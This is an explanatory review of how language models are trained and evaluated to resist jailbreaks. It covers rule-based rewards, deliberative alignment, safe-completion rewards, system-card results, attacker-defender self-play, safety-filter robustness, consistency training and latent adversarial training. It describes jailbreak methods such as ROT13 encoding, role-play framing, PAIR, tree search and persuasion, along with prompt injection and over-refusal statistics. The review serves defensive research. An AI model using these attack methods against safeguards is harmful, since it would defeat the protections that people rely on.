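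A developer could make a component score vary more by starting some training attempts partway into a harmful answer, as Peng and colleagues did with reasoning. *Self-ReSET* (2026) collects such starting points from the model's own unsafe reasoning, so developers don't have to write them by hand. If half of the attempts in the example began after the model had started to comply, the variance at B would rise fiftyfold, from 0.0004 to about 0.02.

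The graded score would then also distinguish early recoveries from late ones. Suppose the supplied opening already contains A. With a reward of 1 − S, an answer that stops there earns 0.85, one that also reveals B earns 0.45, and one that reveals everything earns 0. Every answer in the group has the same penalty for A, so that penalty cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average, and the model learns only from what it added to the opening.

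## OpenAI's graded safety rewards

OpenAI has published several methods for training models on detailed safety feedback. The earliest method scored how well a refusal was written. By August 2025, the company was scoring how much harm an answer could do, whether or not the model refused. It tested these methods mostly on ordinary requests and much less on attacks the models had not seen in training.

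### Refusals as true-or-false statements

People who rate answers for safety training fill the gaps in their instructions with their own judgment. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most of this rating with short statements that a language model can mark as true or false. For example:

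- The answer contains a short apology.
- The answer clearly states that the model can't comply.
- The answer criticizes the user's request or values.
- The answer responds to at least part of the request.

A written policy ranks combinations of statements for each type of request. If a user wants help with a crime, a plain refusal with a brief apology ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and an answer with the forbidden content ranks lowest. If a request is harmless but resembles a harmful one, complying ranks highest.

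The judge estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

H is the score from a reward model that has learned only which answers people find helpful. It does not rank a good refusal above a harmful answer, so the other terms have to do this. JADES and LEAK also use a weighted sum, but Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to the policy's rankings. For each request that called for a refusal, a model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure then looked for weights that minimize the average, over pairs of answers, of

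max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

This loss is zero only if the better answer scores at least 1 point higher. Suppose H is 0.5 for any refusal and 2.0 for a harmful answer. If H were the only term, the loss for a refusal paired with the harmful answer would be 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. With weights of +1.5 for refusing, −1 for criticizing the user and −2 for complying, a polite refusal scores 2.0, a judgmental one 1.0 and the harmful answer 0, so every pair has a loss of zero. With the same weights, a harmful answer could still be helpful enough to outweigh the penalty, and would beat the polite refusal if its H rose above 4.0.

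Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Team members rated the answers without knowing which version produced them. The F1 score combines the two percentages as it does precision and recall for malware classifiers.

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
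| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rule-based rewards had the best F1 score because it made far fewer unnecessary refusals than the model trained on human ratings. But F1 weights harmful answers and unnecessary refusals equally, and the model trained on human ratings was safer in every test. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard classed 1.2% of that model's answers as unsafe, compared with 4.8% for the model trained with rule-based rewards.

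The largest judge marked 93.6% of the statements correctly on answers that researchers had labelled by hand, and the smallest marked 43.8%. Training with a smaller judge produced models that were about as safe but refused more harmless requests. This fits the results for medical rubrics, where judges mostly erred by giving too much credit.

The main results show that the method can adjust the balance between safety and over-refusal on ordinary requests that were not in the training data. Because these results include no jailbreaks written to get past the trained model, they don't show whether its refusals would hold against a held-out attack.

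### Reasoning from the written policy

A model trained with rule-based rewards never reads the policy and has to infer it from the scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this kind of indirect learning is one cause of jailbreaks and over-refusal, and that another is the lack of time to think before answering. The method that Guan and colleagues developed in response addresses both causes:

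1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Add the relevant policy text to each safety-related request and have the model write out its reasoning and an answer. A judge with access to the policy filters the results.
3. Remove the policy text from the requests and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to assign the reward.

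After the third step, the model has to recall the policy from memory. OpenAI used the method for its o-series of reasoning models, beginning with o1. In its published example, a user asks for an untraceable way to take payments and hides the request with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. o1 decodes the message in its reasoning, compares it with the policy, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. A model that had only learned to refuse requests similar to its training examples might not recognize the encoded request as similar.

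OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT and harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from XSTest. It found that o1 had a better combination of robustness and low over-refusal than the other models. The *o1 system card* (2024) also reported substantial improvements on OpenAI's hardest jailbreak tests. In its announcement, OpenAI claims "strong generalization" to situations unlike the training data, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the situations.

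The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that the jailbreaks in these tests had essentially been designed against models without this training, and that attackers had not yet had a chance to target o1's reasoning. He still expected the approach to work against most existing jailbreaks, since a model that works out what the user is really asking for should recognize many of them.

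### Imitation and reasoning compared

Researchers outside OpenAI have tested why reasoning might generalize better than imitating refusals. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with a model whose ordinary refusal training often failed against unfamiliar jailbreaks. They sampled N answers to each attack and scored only the best one. Performance improved significantly as N grew, so they concluded that the model had enough safety knowledge to resist the attacks but didn't use it reliably.

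This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the best of many answers can be safe even if the model often answers unsafely. If a model refuses a jailbreak only 30% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The result shows that the model can refuse these attacks at least sometimes, but not that it understands why they are harmful.

The later version of the study, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, provides more direct evidence. It found that refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts. Training them to use written guidelines to reason about each request significantly improved their resistance to attacks that were not in the training data. Shallow refusals may be one such shortcut.

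Reasoning can also lead a model to comply when it should refuse. Some reasoning models assume a harmless motive, for example that a user who asks how to steal customers' card details is a security tester. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied smaller models that learned to reason about safety from stronger ones, and attributed their remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model. The results also depended on the teacher, as larger teacher models were safer on the training requests.

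OpenAI's results may not carry over to weaker models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues note that few researchers had studied the method in open models, which typically lack advanced reasoning abilities. They propose training models to reason from example cases as well as rules.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

Models trained with deliberative alignment still had to decide whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed how much this decision could depend on wording. They asked o3 for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

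Such requests are dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The user's intent is often impossible to determine, so Yuan and colleagues trained models to control what they reveal instead. During reinforcement learning, one judge scores how well the answer complies with the safety policy (s) and another scores its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

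r = h × s

A severe violation makes s zero, while a borderline one lowers it only partly. An answer can help by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The table uses made-up scores to compare the product with a simple average.

| Answer to a dual-use request | h | s | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete harmful instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
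| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| More detail, with a slight violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The average gives harmful instructions almost as much reward as a bare refusal. The product gives them none, however helpful they are, and also discourages blanket refusal.

However, the product still lets the model trade some safety for helpfulness. In the last row, the extra detail raises helpfulness by 50% and lowers safety by 20%, so the reward goes up. The general overview would earn the higher reward only if the judge scored the detailed answer's safety below 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. The method therefore depends on how heavily the judge penalizes small violations.

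OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to suit the new reward. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice on how to do something illegal. It is now whether the answer would make the harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A model may now give a broad overview of common car-theft methods, but not instructions that a thief could follow. It should still refuse if the user clearly states an intent to cause harm, even if the information is general.

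Both judges receive only the request and the final answer. So, unlike Google's accidental penalty, the reward doesn't directly penalize the model's written reasoning.

### Results on dual-use requests

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The controlled one used two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The second comparison is more realistic, but it provides weaker evidence about the method because the two models also differ in size, data and general ability.

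The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers from each model. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

Safe answers to malicious requests also became more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale in the controlled comparison. Much of this gain follows from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and concrete, appropriate alternatives 3, since the training had rewarded the model for offering alternatives.

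The one exception was malicious requests about illegal activities, where the controlled model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than the one with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues thought the additional failures were probably minor. A reward that lets the model trade a slight violation for more detail could produce this pattern, though they did not test that explanation.

### The severity of the remaining failures

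The reward penalizes severe violations more than mild ones, so it should reduce the harm in the failures that remain. To test this, a separate judge sorted the unsafe answers into four levels, from negligible to high, based on how severe and how likely the potential harm was. In both comparisons, safe-completion training shifted unsafe answers from the upper two levels towards the lower two.

OpenAI also tested o3 and GPT-5 Thinking on 620 requests related to biological risks, some of which only looked dangerous. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

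These figures are shares of unsafe answers, so they can fall just because a model produces more mild failures. If o3 gave 100 unsafe answers, about 43 of them severe, a model could reach 14.7% by giving the same number of severe answers and roughly 190 more mild ones. That did not happen here, because GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3 overall on the same requests. The two models in the controlled comparison were about equally safe on biological requests, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point. Other differences between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 therefore probably account for some of GPT-5 Thinking's safety advantage.

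The judge rated each answer separately, so these figures don't cover an attacker who combines mildly harmful details from several conversations.

### When the judges are alike

All three methods used language models as judges in training, and OpenAI relied on similar judges for much of its testing, so the tests could miss the same problems the training judges missed. thezvi had a related concern that deliberative alignment could reinforce the model's initial mistakes, because the model judges its own outputs during training. He added that OpenAI checked the results against human evaluations afterwards.

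Mu and colleagues acknowledged that their automated test reused the true-or-false statements from training, but their results suggest that this had little effect. On the 790 unsafe requests, the judge from training classed 96.0% of the trained model's answers as safe, OpenAI's moderation model 95.9% and Llama Guard 95.2%. If the model had learned to exploit the training judge's errors, the other two should have found many more unsafe answers.

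The best check on safe-completion training is a comparison by outside reviewers. Three to five people assessed each pair of answers to 2,000 requests, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of pairs, against 30% for the refusal-trained model. In the other comparison, they rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 85% of o3's as safe.

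Most of the measured improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from exploiting the training judges. The reviewers may still have missed some harms, especially in technical answers, because Yuan and colleagues recruited them for their record on general knowledge work. All of these checks also used ordinary requests rather than new attacks.

### Jailbreaks of GPT-5

The safe-completion study did not report a test with held-out jailbreaks. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that several groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5 after its release in August 2025. According to SC Media, GPT-5 also performed about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on the StrongREJECT jailbreaks, although it had been safer than o3 on ordinary malicious requests.

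This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 results, in which o1 did better than GPT-4o on jailbreaks from the same source. The later test may have used a newer version of GPT-4o or a less demanding measure. Grading the output brought no clear improvement over refusal training on these known attacks. A few successful jailbreaks also don't show how often new ones would work.

### System cards from 2026

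OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its standard test of disallowed requests was no longer informative because recent models scored almost perfectly. It introduced a harder test based on real conversations that its models were not yet handling well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of answers without disallowed content for five successive models.

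| Type of request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

Scores improved considerably for hate, got worse for gore, and changed by a few points in both directions for the other two categories. The test counts each answer as either allowed or disallowed, so it can't show whether the remaining failures became less severe. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that it would produce disallowed content about as often as GPT-5.5.

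Sol also did about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers who adapted their approach over several messages. In this test, a model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI warned that the results become less reliable as the number of attempts grows, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would withstand all 100 of 100 attempts only about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰).

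OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra scores as well as or better than Sol on disallowed requests and over-refuses less. It also includes the test that the earlier studies lacked. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused at a high rate. The set exaggerates Astra's lead over older models because OpenAI instructed the attackers to write prompts that worked on those models.

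A second test used adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and described as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra again did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence that its robustness generalizes. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI credits these gains to new training techniques designed for robustness, including attacks generated by other models. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, who tested ordinary requests, OpenAI did not publish a comparison in which only the safety reward changed. Astra's resistance to held-out attackers therefore can't be attributed to graded rewards, and may come more from the attacks it trained against.

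## Refusal training and safety filters tested on new attacks

With small open models, researchers can change one thing at a time and so make the comparison that OpenAI's system cards lack. Several teams have trained such models on one set of attacks and tested them on others, and one team used a fine-grained harm metric to produce the training attacks.

### An attacker trained on a harm score

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained two models against each other. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4, rewrites a harmful request so that the other model will answer it. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, serves first as the target and then as the defender. The attacker saw no examples of jailbreaks. Its instructions told it to preserve the intent of the request, and it had to find out through reinforcement learning which rewrites worked. Its reward was

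reward = bypass × fidelity

Bypass is the StrongREJECT score of the target's answer, which is zero for a refusal. Fidelity, also between 0 and 1, is another judge's estimate of how fully the answer fulfills the original request. Three of the researchers rated 100 answers to check this judge, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with their average ratings.

The reward multiplies the bypass and fidelity scores because an attacker can earn a high bypass score by taking the harm out of the request. Suppose the attacker rewrites a request for a way to steal a car as a question about how car alarms work. If the target answers in detail, the rewrite might score 1.0 for bypass and 0.1 for fidelity. A real jailbreak that gets a vague answer might score 0.4 for bypass and 0.6 for fidelity. Averaging the scores gives the harmless question 0.55 and the jailbreak 0.50, so training on the average would teach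 the attacker to change the subject. Multiplying them gives the harmless question 0.10 and the jailbreak 0.24. OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies safety by helpfulness for much the same reason.

The graded harm score shapes only the attacks. The defender's own reward treats harm as a matter of yes or no. An answer that complies with a harmful request earns 0, and a refusal earns

reward = 0.55 + 0.45 × Q

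where Q is a judge's rating of how well the refusal explains itself and points the user to something constructive. CHASE therefore uses a harm metric to find training examples and doesn't train the defender to lower the score directly.

The defender trained on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 of the attacker's successful rewrites. Both models trained with GRPO, which at first gave the defender little to learn from because it refused nearly every plain request and answered nearly every rewrite. Even so, it went from refusing none of the rewrites to refusing 48%. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many answers to each rewrite, kept the best refusal, and trained the defender to imitate it. They also included refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary requests in the training data.

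To test whether the choice of training attacks mattered or only the training procedure, they trained a second defender the same way on stored attacks from a single family, PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its request after each refusal. The table shows how much each defender lowered the mean StrongREJECT score. The two figures in each cell are for requests from BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, two public test sets.

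| Attack | Score before training | CHASE defender | Defender trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (adapts to refusals) | 0.629 / 0.705 | −28.3% / −19.9% | −87.3% / −72.3% |
| TAP (tree search) | 0.575 / 0.501 | −46.1% / −54.3% | −9.2% / −13.4% |
| AutoDAN (automatic optimization) | 0.618 / 0.509 | −50.8% / −74.9% | −12.8% / −26.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.472 / 0.646 | −48.9% / −53.9% | +1.1% / −8.2% |
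| Translation into rare languages | 0.091 / 0.040 | −13.2% / +187.5% | −11.0% / +210.0% |
| Mean of all ten tests | 0.479 | −43.2% | −28.6% |

The CHASE defender trained on none of these five attack families, yet its mean harm score fell by 43.2%. The defender trained on PAIR did very well against PAIR but poorly against almost all the other attacks. Comparing the two defenders' means understates this contrast, because the PAIR defender's mean includes the family it trained on. On tree search, automatic optimization and persuasion, which were new to both defenders, the mean score fell by about 55% for the CHASE defender and about 11% for the PAIR defender.

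This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks determines how far the refusals generalize. It is weaker evidence that the harm metric matters, because the comparison changed the attacks but not the reward that produced them. An attacker trained on a yes-or-no verdict might have found equally useful rewrites.

### What lowered the score

A StrongREJECT score can fall because the model refuses more often or because its answers become less specific or less convincing. Across the ten tests, the share of refusals rose from 33% to about 52%. If the remaining answers had been as harmful as before, this would have lowered the mean score by about 29%, roughly two thirds of the actual improvement. The rest came from weaker answers. On JailbreakBench requests under PAIR, the defender refused 11% of the time both before and after training, so the whole 19.9% reduction came from weaker answers.

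The defender's answers may have been weaker because it withheld details or because it had become a worse model. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality scored out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities.

Refusals of translated JailbreakBench requests instead dropped from 92% to 77%. The answered requests must have averaged a score of about 0.5, although Markasserithodi and colleagues consider the overall mean of 0.115 negligible. That mean includes the 77% of requests that scored zero. The training data was all in English, and training on English rewrites seems to have slightly weakened the model's existing refusals in other languages.

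The results for PAIR depended heavily on whether the attacker could respond to the defender. JailbreakBench's stored PAIR attacks, which were written for other models, had a 0% success rate. When PAIR ran against the CHASE defender, the mean score stayed at 0.45 on one set of requests and 0.57 on the other. Testing only with the stored PAIR attacks would have missed this weakness. Stored role-play prompts written by people still worked 27.8% of the time.

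The attacker had discovered that fiction and role-play get past refusals, and the defender learned to refuse requests framed that way, even harmless ones. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests but answered only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of the requests for definitions, but 16% of the questions about fictional characters' privacy and 8% of the prompts set in a harmless context such as a game or a story.

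Markasserithodi and colleagues regard this drawback as part of the defence, because most jailbreaks that people share online involve some kind of pretending. Fiction is a common sign of a jailbreak, as the word "click" was of spam, but an attacker can drop the story and keep the request.

They then repeated the cycle twice, each time training the attacker against the latest defender. The mean harm score was 66.1% below the starting point after the second round and 76.0% below it after the third. By then, scores under PAIR had also fallen by more than 60%. Over the same rounds, the attacker's yes-or-no success rate rose from 51% to 76%, while the StrongREJECT score of its attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The attacker was getting more answers, but they were less useful, so the success rate alone would have made the defence look as if it were failing. Chat quality and over-refusal were measured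 only in the first round, so the later defenders may have done worse on both.

StrongREJECT guided the attacker and also graded most of the tests, so harmful answers that it fails to detect would neither guide the attacker nor count in those tests. The 0% result on stored attacks came from JailbreakBench's own judge, which is a different model, but no person checked the main results.

### How much variety the training needs

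Other teams have also found that training on a wider range of attacks helps. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained models to draft a short summary of their answer, check it against a safety policy and only then reply. The method assumes that a jailbreak can disguise a harmful request but that the harm will still be visible in the answer. A model trained on one public collection of jailbreaks was less resistant to unseen kinds than one whose training data also included three other kinds. The second model also had more examples, about 80,000 against 63,000, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because in another test 500 examples worked about as well as the full set.

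Their best version used reinforcement learning with only yes-or-no rewards. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as in CHASE, the mean harm score over eight test conditions fell from 0.42 to 0.02, according to a StrongREJECT grader not used in training. Under tree search, which was also not used in training, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.01. The model also answered 99.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 93.6%. The two studies ran the attacks and the graders differently, so comparing their scores directly would be unfair, but large gains on new attacks don't require a graded harm score.

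The difference in over-refusal may come from the harmless half of the training data. The CHASE defender's harmless examples were ordinary requests, so a fictional setting in its training data nearly always meant a harmful request. Cao and colleagues included about 29,000 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. A model trained on both harmful and harmless requests in that style has to tell them apart by their purpose.

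A defence doesn't always need to be trained on varied attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a small number of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. It rejected 96.44% of attacks when trained on harmful requests with no jailbreaks, and 96.58% when trained on plain requests and two families of jailbreak. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. The method may change too little of the model to memorize attack patterns, and may mainly strengthen a distinction the model has already learned. That is a guess, but it fits the evidence that models often detect harmful content internally without refusing.

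An attacker trained against a defender that never changes tends to repeat a few tricks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that such an attacker's prompts clustered tightly, even when it started from varied requests. When attacker and defender trained together, the attacks were much more varied, and the defender became more robust than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI has adopted this approach on a large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write that models quickly overfit to the patterns in small attack datasets. They trained an attacking model against many different defenders at once and used it to train GPT-5.6, mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads.

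### Safety filters on public and new prompts

Safety classifiers can overfit to familiar attacks in the same way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Richard Young tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he wrote for the study. Accuracy is the share of prompts a filter correctly blocked or let through. The table shows five of the ten filters.

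| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

The filters that did best on public prompts lost the most accuracy on new ones. Young recommends judging filters by how well they generalize and says the last one generalizes best, but its accuracy had little room to fall because it was already wrong on nearly half of the public prompts. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the request as an ordinary chatbot would instead of classifying it.

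The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts (about 500, compared with only 10 in the new set), so a filter that let everything through would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The study's other figures suggest that Qwen3Guard's detection rate on harmful prompts alone falls from about 91% to about 30%, so its large drop is not just a result of the different mix. The smaller Granite filter detects close to 50% of harmful prompts in both sets, which means the mix explains most of the 6.5-point gap in its overall score.

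Young's first explanation for the collapse is that the filters' training data may have been contaminated with the public prompts or close copies of them. A filter could then match a prompt to its training data without detecting the harm in it. This would resemble the case of the malware classifiers that had been trained on other members of the families they were tested on.

A difference in style between the public and new prompts could produce the same numbers. The public prompts tend to state their purpose openly, while most of the new ones present the request as business or research. Together, the filters misjudged 96.8% of the 28 prompts with a business framing and 76.6% of the 47 with a research framing. They misjudged between 9% and 28% of the plain requests from JailbreakBench, depending on the category. But they also misjudged 57% of the jailbreaks that users had shared online in 2022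 and 2023, so being public was not enough to make a prompt easy, which somewhat supports the style explanation.

Some of the new prompts may also have been too mild to count as attacks. One example in the study is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would want a filter to allow. Young reports high agreement among the people who labelled the prompts, but acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to work. He concludes that the test can't prove contamination. Rewriting the old requests in the new style, and writing new requests in the old style, would separate the two explanations.

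Changing the topic of the prompts instead of their style had a milder effect. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four topics from a filter's training data and then tested the filter on them. Accuracy dropped notably only on copyright violations, to 62.2%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so they covered new topics in a familiar style. Together with Young's results, this suggests that filters have more trouble with an unfamiliar way of asking than with an unfamiliar harm.

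### Consistent answers across phrasings

If style is the difficulty, a developer can use consistency training to teach a model to ignore it. This method pairs a plain request with the same request inside a jailbreak, and trains the model to respond to the jailbreak as it does to the plain request. It doesn't require a harm score, but it works only if the model already refuses the plain request.

In the simplest version, the model's refusal of the plain request is saved and the model learns to repeat it when it sees the jailbreak. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, suspected that this teaches a model to memorize the training prompts. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the jailbreak. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then indicates how likely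 it would have been to write each token:

difference = log P(token | jailbreak, trained model) − log P(token | plain request, frozen copy)

Suppose the model opens with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.6, while the copy gives it 0.001. The difference in log probability is log(600), or about 6.4, and training makes that opening much less likely. If the model opens with "I'm", at 0.3 against the copy's 0.9, the difference is −1.1, and training makes that opening more likely. Training also corrects later tokens, but the copy's probabilities for them are conditioned on the same opening. If the copy's refusals are shallow, it may continue a harmful answer that has already begun, so this method probably does little for refusals beyond the first few words.

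Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests. On stored jailbreaks of other requests, both versions reduced the attack success rate from 32–38% without a defence to 0–4%, so this test could show little difference between them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had shown that adaptive attackers could defeat most published defences. Han and colleagues therefore also trained a separate attacker against each defended model, using the StrongREJECT score as its reward and allowing it up to 40 attempts per request. The table shows each attacker's success rate on 83 requests, followed by the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

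| Model | No defence | Saved refusals | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% / 40.9% | 16.9% / 39.4% | 0.0% / 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 57.1% | 12.0% / 16.7% | 1.2% / 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 62.6% | 0.0% / 3.5% | 0.0% / 57.6% |

Training on the model's own answers was clearly better on both Qwen models. On gpt-oss-20b, both versions had 0% attack success, but the model trained on saved refusals was nearly useless, scoring 3.5% on questions where guessing would give about 25%. Even when trained on its own answers, Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on the science questions and 22 on a mathematics test, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

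The near-zero success rates are also limited by the kind of attack tested and the threshold for success. All the training jailbreaks were role-play and scenario prompts of the PAIR kind, the adaptive attacker started from similar examples, and Han and colleagues did not test other families. The defender that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained on PAIR attacks did very well against PAIR too, but failed against persuasion and tree search. Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer scored at least 0.75, so a fairly specific and convincing answer with a score of 0.625 would have counted as a successful defence.

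### Attacks on internal representations

Latent adversarial training attacks a model's hidden states instead of using written jailbreaks. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model passes on as it processes text. During training, an attack algorithm changes the hidden state at one layer until the model starts to answer a harmful request, and the developer then trains the model to refuse despite the change. This is the min-max objective from image classification, applied to hidden states instead of pixels.

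In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted form, in which the attacker searches for the change that makes one particular harmful answer most likely. According to *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this repeatedly exposes the model to the same kind of failure, usually direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages.

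In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) pointed out that models which resist elaborate optimized attacks may still answer a request that someone has translated or put into the past tense. They attributed this to the training prompts, which cover too little of ordinary language even though adversarial training searches hard for the worst change around each one. To address this, they started from a harmful answer and had another model generate 1,000 requests that could have led to it. They ran these requests on the target model, kept the 16 whose answers scored highest on StrongREJECT, and applied latent training to those 16. As in CHASE, they used the fine-grained metric to select training examples.

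Hu and colleagues proved that the gap between the loss on generated prompts and the loss on real ones is at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the generated prompts differ from the requests people would write for the same answers. The bound is reassuring only if ε is small, and an attacker who invents a new style makes ε larger.

Chen and colleagues kept the requests simple and varied the internal changes. Their attacker learns 512 changes at once, and its objective rewards effects that are large and different, as measured by the nuclear norm. For two effects of length 1, the norm is √2 (about 1.41) if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The objective therefore rewards a second kind of failure more than a repeat of the first.

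They tested the result on seven kinds of jailbreak, with no written jailbreaks in the training data. The table gives the mean StrongREJECT score over the seven (from 0 to 100), followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Model | Before | Targeted training | Hu and colleagues' method | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 / 5.6% | 10.2 / 21.5% | 8.7 / 15.4% | 4.1 / 12.5% |
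| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 / 10.0% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 6.3 / 27.4% | 4.2 / 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 / 1.2% | 12.7 / 4.7% | 10.9 / 3.3% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

Every method generalized to written jailbreaks to some extent and increased over-refusal. The real increase may be larger than the measured one, because Chen and colleagues took borderline harmless prompts for training from the same collection they used to measure over-refusal. Variety helped most against attacks that disguise a request as computer code. On the Qwen model, targeted training lowered the score for these attacks only from 23.3 to 19.9, while the new method lowered it to 6.3.

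In a further experiment, the 64 most dissimilar of the 512 changes protected the model as well as the full set, while a single targeted change protected it much less. Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than number. The experiment shows that 512 changes are more than necessary, but they did not test 64 changes picked at random, which might have worked equally well. Tree search, which revises its requests in response to the model's answers, remained the most successful attack on two of the three models, with scores above 11.

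## Anthropic's safety classifiers and the Fable 5 fix of June 2026

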